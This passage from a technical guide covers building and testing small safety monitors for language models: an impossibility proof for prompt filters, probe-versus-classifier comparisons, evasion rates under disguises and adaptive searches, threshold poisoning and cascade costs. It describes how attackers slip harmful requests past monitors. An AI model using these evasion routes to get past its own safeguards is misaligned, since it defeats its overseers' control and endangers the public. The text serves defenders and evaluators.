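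The theorem assumes that the filter has no access to the model's weights or activations, although its developer may have queried the model while training the filter. The filter also has to let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could block everything. Finally, the theorem makes the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist, which someone can make quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

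The standard puzzle asks for the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. The only known general method is to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the last. Whoever chose the primes can shorten the work by reducing the exponent first. With *n* = 5 × 7 = 35, *r* = 3 and *t* = 1,000,000, an outsider would need a million squarings. The maker can replace the exponent 2^1,000,000 with its remainder on division by (5 − 1)(7 − 1) = 24, which is 16. Four squarings then give 3^16, which leaves a remainder of 11. Anyone can factor 35, so real puzzles use primes with hundreds of digits.

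In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. A language model makes random choices as it writes, so the attacker has one write an innocent-looking prompt, using the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of random numbers. The protected model recovers those numbers from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

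No ordinary chat model treats prompts this way, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. They prove that no fast outside filter works for every possible model. An operator needs a filter for one model, though, and the proof does not show that current models contain such a mechanism. Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, as with a flaw that cost users of Ethereum, a system for digital contracts, over $60 million in 2016.

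A monitor on the replies would also catch a harmful answer written in plain language. Ball and colleagues' second theorem is about replies and holds even for filters that run longer than the model, but it concerns replies whose harm nobody can recognise in a reasonable time. People can quickly recognise the harm in readable instructions for something dangerous, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

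The revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments with 1,097 published attack prompts. Llama Guard 2 8B let through 34% of them unencoded and 66% to 88% encoded, depending on the encoding. Shield Gemma 2B let through 79% unencoded and 78% to 92% encoded. The experiments used simple encodings rather than time-lock puzzles, so they support the informal argument better than the theorem. The paper concludes that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. The theorem doesn't establish this for real models, but it gives good reason not to expect a guarantee from a small outside filter.

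### Using the protected model's own activations

A probe avoids one of the theorem's assumptions because its input comes from inside the protected model, so the probe can use the model's own interpretation of the text. But if the model decodes a disguised request only while writing the reply, the probe has to keep running during the reply.

Cunningham and colleagues built a probe that takes activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and updates its score with each token. They compared it with two separate classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of that size, on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with weapons. They set all three thresholds to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the larger one, but it also flagged more harmless scientific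 questions.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the larger classifier's than the two separate classifiers' mistakes did with each other. Averaging the probe's raw score with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone.

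Those exchanges came from earlier attacks that were not aimed at the probe. People did try to defeat the final system, in which a probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for a single large classifier. Those are too few weaknesses to show which is more robust, but the final system used about a fortieth of the computation.

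Kramár and colleagues tested whether a probe still works when the attack changes. They compared probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini models that they asked for a verdict. The probe they selected averages its scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so harmless padding dilutes the score less. The table gives the share of attacks missed.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Very long prompts | Published disguises | New rewrites as stories |
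|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, asked | 11.4% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked | 16.0% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models and matched or beat Flash on the first three kinds of attack, but it missed twice as many of the rewrites as Flash did. These were real evasions, because a rewrite counted only if the protected model's reply was harmful. The protected model could recognise many of them when asked, which suggests that the probe had not learned to use all the information in the activations. Pro is the most capable of the three language models, but it missed more attacks than Flash in every column, though it raised slightly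 fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts.

A probe can score well on standard test sets without using the model's understanding. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three such sets, for probes with 12.6 million parameters on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, but leaves robustness to attack for later work. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), harmful and harmless prompts in most such sets use visibly different words, so a probe may only be detecting keywords. A fair test would compare the probe with a text-only classifier on prompts whose words don't reveal the label.

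Probes also require access to the protected model's activations, which rules out anyone who rents a model through an ordinary interface. An operator who switches to an unrelated model has to train a new probe, though the same paper reports that linear probes can carry over from a base model to models distilled from it.

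## Setting up and reporting on a small monitor

The remaining setup decisions are much the same whether the monitor is a probe, an encoder or a classifier on embeddings. Their order matters because, for example, a threshold set on uncleaned input will be wrong once the input is cleaned. As an illustration, a hypothetical chat service uses a small monitor to check all of its million daily messages, 100 of which are harmful.

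### What the monitor has to withstand

The operator should first write down the perturbation set and what the attacker can see. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advise developers to turn their usage policies into requirements, and to name the attackers and assumptions behind each one. For the invented service, the statement might cover English or Spanish requests for help with malware, with up to one misspelling per word, look-alike letters, or 2,000 words of added text. It might assume that the attacker sees only refusals and has 50 attempts.

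Each part of the statement requires a particular test. If the attacker has 50 attempts, the tester should limit the search to 50 queries. If the weights are public, that limit doesn't apply, and the tester should use gradients and as many queries as the budget allows.

Changing the statement after the test results arrive is a bad sign, especially if the change removes a kind of attack that the monitor failed on. Another bad sign is that most of the evasions found in live traffic are of kinds the statement doesn't cover.

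### Cleaning the input

Cleaning comes before testing and threshold setting because it changes the scores. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor of the same name that turns each prompt into a vector with a public embedding model of 33 million parameters and classifies the vector with a set of small decision trees. The monitor caught all 100 harmful prompts written in a common encoding when a program decoded them first, and 7% without this cleaning step.

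The same cleaning step could mistake ordinary text for encoded text. The published formula treats any four characters from the encoding's alphabet as a sign of encoded text, so the word "wool" would qualify, though the working program is presumably stricter. An operator can check for such mistakes by counting, separately for each language and for program code, how many ordinary messages the step alters and how many of those get a different verdict. A high count in one group means that the step is damaging ordinary text.

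After removing invisible characters, the operator can send the cleaned text to both the monitor and the protected model, so an attacker can't exploit a difference between their inputs.

### Testing on harmful and harmless text

Testers should apply every alteration in the statement to harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, since some guard models catch misspelt harmful requests only because they flag odd text in general. If the share of altered harmless prompts flagged rises almost as fast as the share of altered harmful prompts caught, the monitor is detecting the alteration rather than the harmful content.

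Ordinary harmless messages are also too easy a test. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions. XSTest is a public set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that one guard model flagged 4.8% of them, which it presents as a good result. At that rate, if 1% of the invented service's messages were like these, they alone would cause 480 false alarms a day.

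The results should include the worst case for each prompt as well as the average. The figures below are for Llama Guard 3 8B and come from the tests by Bassani and Sanchez.

| Alteration | Average miss rate | Prompts missed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of typo | 9.4% | 20% |
| Six kinds of disguise | 9.0% | 32% |

Disguises are clearly more dangerous than typos when an attacker can try all of them, even though they look slightly less dangerous on average. This is because different disguises fail on different prompts, while the typos tend to succeed on the same ones.

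The worst-case figure depends on the number of attempts, so it is hard to interpret without that number. If the figure is still rising steeply at the last attempt, the test stopped too early. Bassani and Sanchez also warn that 100 prompts are enough to reveal weakness but not to establish robustness. Even a monitor that missed none of 100 could have a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

### Attacks kept out of training

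A monitor can do well on a test because it recognises where the test prompts came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* measured this with linear probes trained on 18 public datasets. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, as is usual, but 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training. The chance that a harmful prompt scored below a harmless one therefore rose from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11. Across four models, the gap in AUC was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

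Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could label these prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier trained to identify which dataset each prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time. An operator can run the same check, and a high score is a sign that ordinary test results are inflated. Reweighting the training data and several other standard remedies did not close the gap.

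The operator should leave some whole families of attack, and some whole sources of harmless text, out of training. If the monitor performs much worse on the left-out families than on familiar ones, it has learned particular attacks. A small gap is less conclusive. Kanwat's trained guard, for example, passed such a test and then failed against a search guided by its own scores. The operator should therefore also run an adaptive search, within the limits in the statement. Once developers have used a left-out family to choose between versions of the monitor, they need a new family for testing.

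### Setting the threshold

A threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages would give the hypothetical service about 10,000 false alarms a day. The table also lists the false negative rates that Bassani and Sanchez measured for Llama Guard 3 8B.

| Harmful messages | False negative rate | Missed, out of 100 | Caught | Share of all flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1% | 1 | 99 | 0.98% |
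| Worst of five typos | 20% | 20 | 80 | 0.79% |
| Worst of six disguises | 32% | 32 | 68 | 0.68% |

In every row, fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, so refusing every flagged message would turn away about 100 honest requests for each harmful one. The flag count can help operators notice a badly set threshold, but it is almost useless for noticing evasion because nearly all flags are false alarms. If attackers switched from plain messages to the best disguises, the monitor would miss 31 more harmful messages a day, but the total number of flags would fall by only 0.3%.

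Reflex-Guard shows how sharply the choice of threshold can affect detection. At its default threshold of 0.25, it caught none of 60 prompts from one attack family, which wraps harmful requests in a harmless-looking frame. It still caught none at 0.07, but it caught 33% at 0.06, 58% at 0.05, 75% at 0.04 and 100% at 0.03.

Ahmed and colleagues report that the lower threshold of 0.03 did no harm to honest users, because none of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027. This doesn't fit their other figures. They give the same classifier a precision of 95.2% at 0.25, so nearly one flag in 20 was a false alarm. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so the same prompts can't produce false alarms at 0.25 and none at 0.03. Ahmed and colleagues also say that most of the missed prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so the classifier would still miss them at the new threshold.

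The lower threshold's effect on harmless prompts is therefore unknown. The harmless prompts all came from one collection, which also supplied the harmless training data. Even if the count of zero false positives is correct, 2,000 prompts are too few to rule out a rate of up to about 0.15%, which would mean 1,500 false alarms a day in the invented service. An operator who wants to copy this choice should first try the lower threshold on a sample of their own traffic.

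Updating the underlying language model can also change a monitor's false positive rate, even if its threshold was originally set well. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would increase the invented service's false alarms from 10,000 a day to about 151,000.

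AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in these tests. It depends only on the order of the scores, so an update that adds the same amount to every score leaves AUC unchanged while pushing harmless messages over the threshold. Operators should therefore check the false positive rate after an update, including when a supplier changes the model behind embeddings they buy.

The operator can fix this by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold, which requires no new labels. But someone has to protect that set from tampering. With 1,000 stored prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the threshold rose so far that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

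### What refusals give away

The operator should hide the monitor's scores from users, which disables some attackers' searches and slows others. Attackers also learn from refusals, so the monitor's refusals should look like the protected model's own, though delays can still reveal the difference. Ahmed and colleagues report about 50 milliseconds for their monitor and 255 for Llama Guard 2. If a system sent only doubtful messages to a slower classifier, a user could perhaps tell from the delay which messages had looked doubtful.

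Counting flags per account gives more protection, because an attacker who uses trial and error to find a message that passes will raise many flags. But honest users raise flags too. If 10,000 honest users each sent 100 messages in a day, and each message had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 34 users would get five or more flags that day. In practice, false alarms will be concentrated among people who write about medicine, security or crime for a living. If most suspended accounts belong to such people, the limit is too strict or the monitor is reacting to their vocabulary. The sign of an attacker's search is a run of near-identical messages that raise flags, followed by one that passes.

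### Sending doubtful messages to a stronger classifier

A second classifier lets the operator lower the first threshold without refusing more honest requests. If the first stage costs 1 unit per message, the second costs *k* units, and the first stage sends on a share *e* of the traffic, then

cost per message = 1 + e·k

Suppose the invented service lowers its threshold until it flags 5% of messages, and sends those 50,000 messages a day to a stronger classifier that costs 50 times as much to run. If the first classifier costs 1 unit per message, the second adds an average of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units. The total is 3.5 units per message, compared with 50 for running the stronger classifier on everything.

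If the lower threshold catches 95 of the 100 harmful messages, and the second classifier confirms 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones, the system produces about 86 correct flags and 500 false alarms. About 15% of its flags are therefore correct. The five harmful messages that the first stage missed never reach the second.

That calculation uses the second classifier to confirm flags, so a message is refused only if both classifiers flag it. The operator could instead use the second classifier to screen the messages that the first stage passed, and refuse a message if either classifier flags it. This would catch more harmful messages, but the second classifier would process 950,000 messages a day, at 47.5 times the first stage's cost. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes an earlier implementation that combined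 the cost of confirming flags with the detections from screening passed messages. No real system has that combination, so cost and catch rate must be calculated for the same arrangement.

When a second classifier must confirm each flag from the first, the pair's catch rate is the product of their two catch rates, and its false-flag rate is the product of their two false-flag rates, if the classifiers make independent mistakes. In an example from *Agentic Security* (2026), the first stage catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, and the second catches 85% and wrongly flags 10%. Together they catch 76.5% and wrongly flag 3%. *Agentic Security* also warns that two classifiers from one model family tend to fail on the same inputs. A second stage that agrees with nearly every flag from the first probably adds little.

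Kramár and colleagues instead trusted their probe when its score was very high or very low, and sent the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending Flash about 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, and the combination could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. The error bars were wide, so the exact best share to send is uncertain.

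The width of such a band needs care when the threshold is low. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 on either side sends scores from 0.10 to 0.20 to the second classifier, but a margin of 0.15 sends everything from 0 to 0.30. Most ordinary messages score near 0, so the wider margin would send most of the traffic to that classifier.

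A band also fails if the monitor is confident when it is wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three small encoders that detect instructions planted to mislead a model, including both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. It set each detector's threshold for 1% false positives on one dataset and kept that threshold for four other kinds of test data. On the test sets that contained attacks, the false negative rate ranged from 1% to 97%. On average, the detectors gave missed attacks a 99% to 100% probability of being harmless, so no reasonable band would have included most of them.

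Calibration error, the usual check on confidence, can miss this. It measures how far a classifier's scores are from the true frequencies. One detector had a low error of 0.06 over all texts but 0.91 on the attacks alone, because most of the texts were harmless. In the invented service, 20 confident misses in a million messages would add at most 0.00002 to the overall error.

Auditing a random sample of passed messages will also find few of the misses. If 20 harmful messages a day get through, a daily sample of 10,000 would contain one about every five days. The operator will learn more by regularly testing the whole system with known harmful texts, altered in the ways the statement lists.

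### Anthropic's two-stage system

Cunningham and colleagues published compute use, refusals and attack results for four successive designs. They say an attack reveals a serious weakness if it gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computation (first design = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
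|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The third design shows why the first stage has to use very little compute. Its small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. By the formula above, the total is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the compute. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removes nearly all of that 77%.

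In the final design, the second stage doesn't simply overrule the first. For the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe sends on, the system combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

A strong signal from the probe can therefore lead to a refusal even when the classifier's output weakly suggests that the request is harmless. The refusal rate comes from a month of production traffic and includes any correct refusals, so the false refusal rate was at most 0.05%.

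The final design had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses after an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, and nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. But if it had been no stronger than the first design, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Such tests can also miss attacks. In the organised test of the third design, no attack worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the test later found some that did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

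OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biological risks, according to *Exstill* (2026), with a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model.

### What a robustness report should state

Readers should be able to tell from the report which attacks the monitor has faced and how it would affect ordinary traffic. The example entries below are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement and attacker | Malware requests in English and Spanish; attacker sees refusals only and has 50 attempts |
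| Version tested | Monitor, tokenizer, cleaning steps and protected model, with dates |
| Threshold | Set on 20,000 harmless messages from last month; flags 1.0% of a new sample |
| Test texts | 500 harmful, 5,000 ordinary, 500 harmless but alarming; sources and overlap with training |
| Each kind of alteration | Typos: 9% missed on average, 20% at least once in five attempts; 2% of altered harmless texts flagged |
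| Families left out of training | Paraphrase and added documents: 35% missed |
| Adaptive search | 50 queries per request, using labels only; 41% passed |
| Useful answers | Of the altered requests that passed, the protected model answered 30% |
| Second stage | Confirms flags; 5% of traffic sent on; cost and catch rate of the whole system |
| Next test | In three months, or after any change to the models |

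If the stated attacker can see scores, the tester should rescale any overconfident ones and then use the scores in the search. The report should include a certificate only if it also gives the certificate's perturbation set and the number of classifier runs it needs per message. That number is often too high for live traffic.

The AI Security Institute also recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or check it, and that developers repeat the assessment regularly, because new attacks appear after release. The table of misses in a full report shows an attacker which alteration to try first. The institute suggests sharing the full justification with relevant third parties and publishing a version with sensitive details removed. The public version can still give the false positive rate, the worst-case miss rate and the number of attempts that rate is based on, without identifying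 the alteration that worked best.
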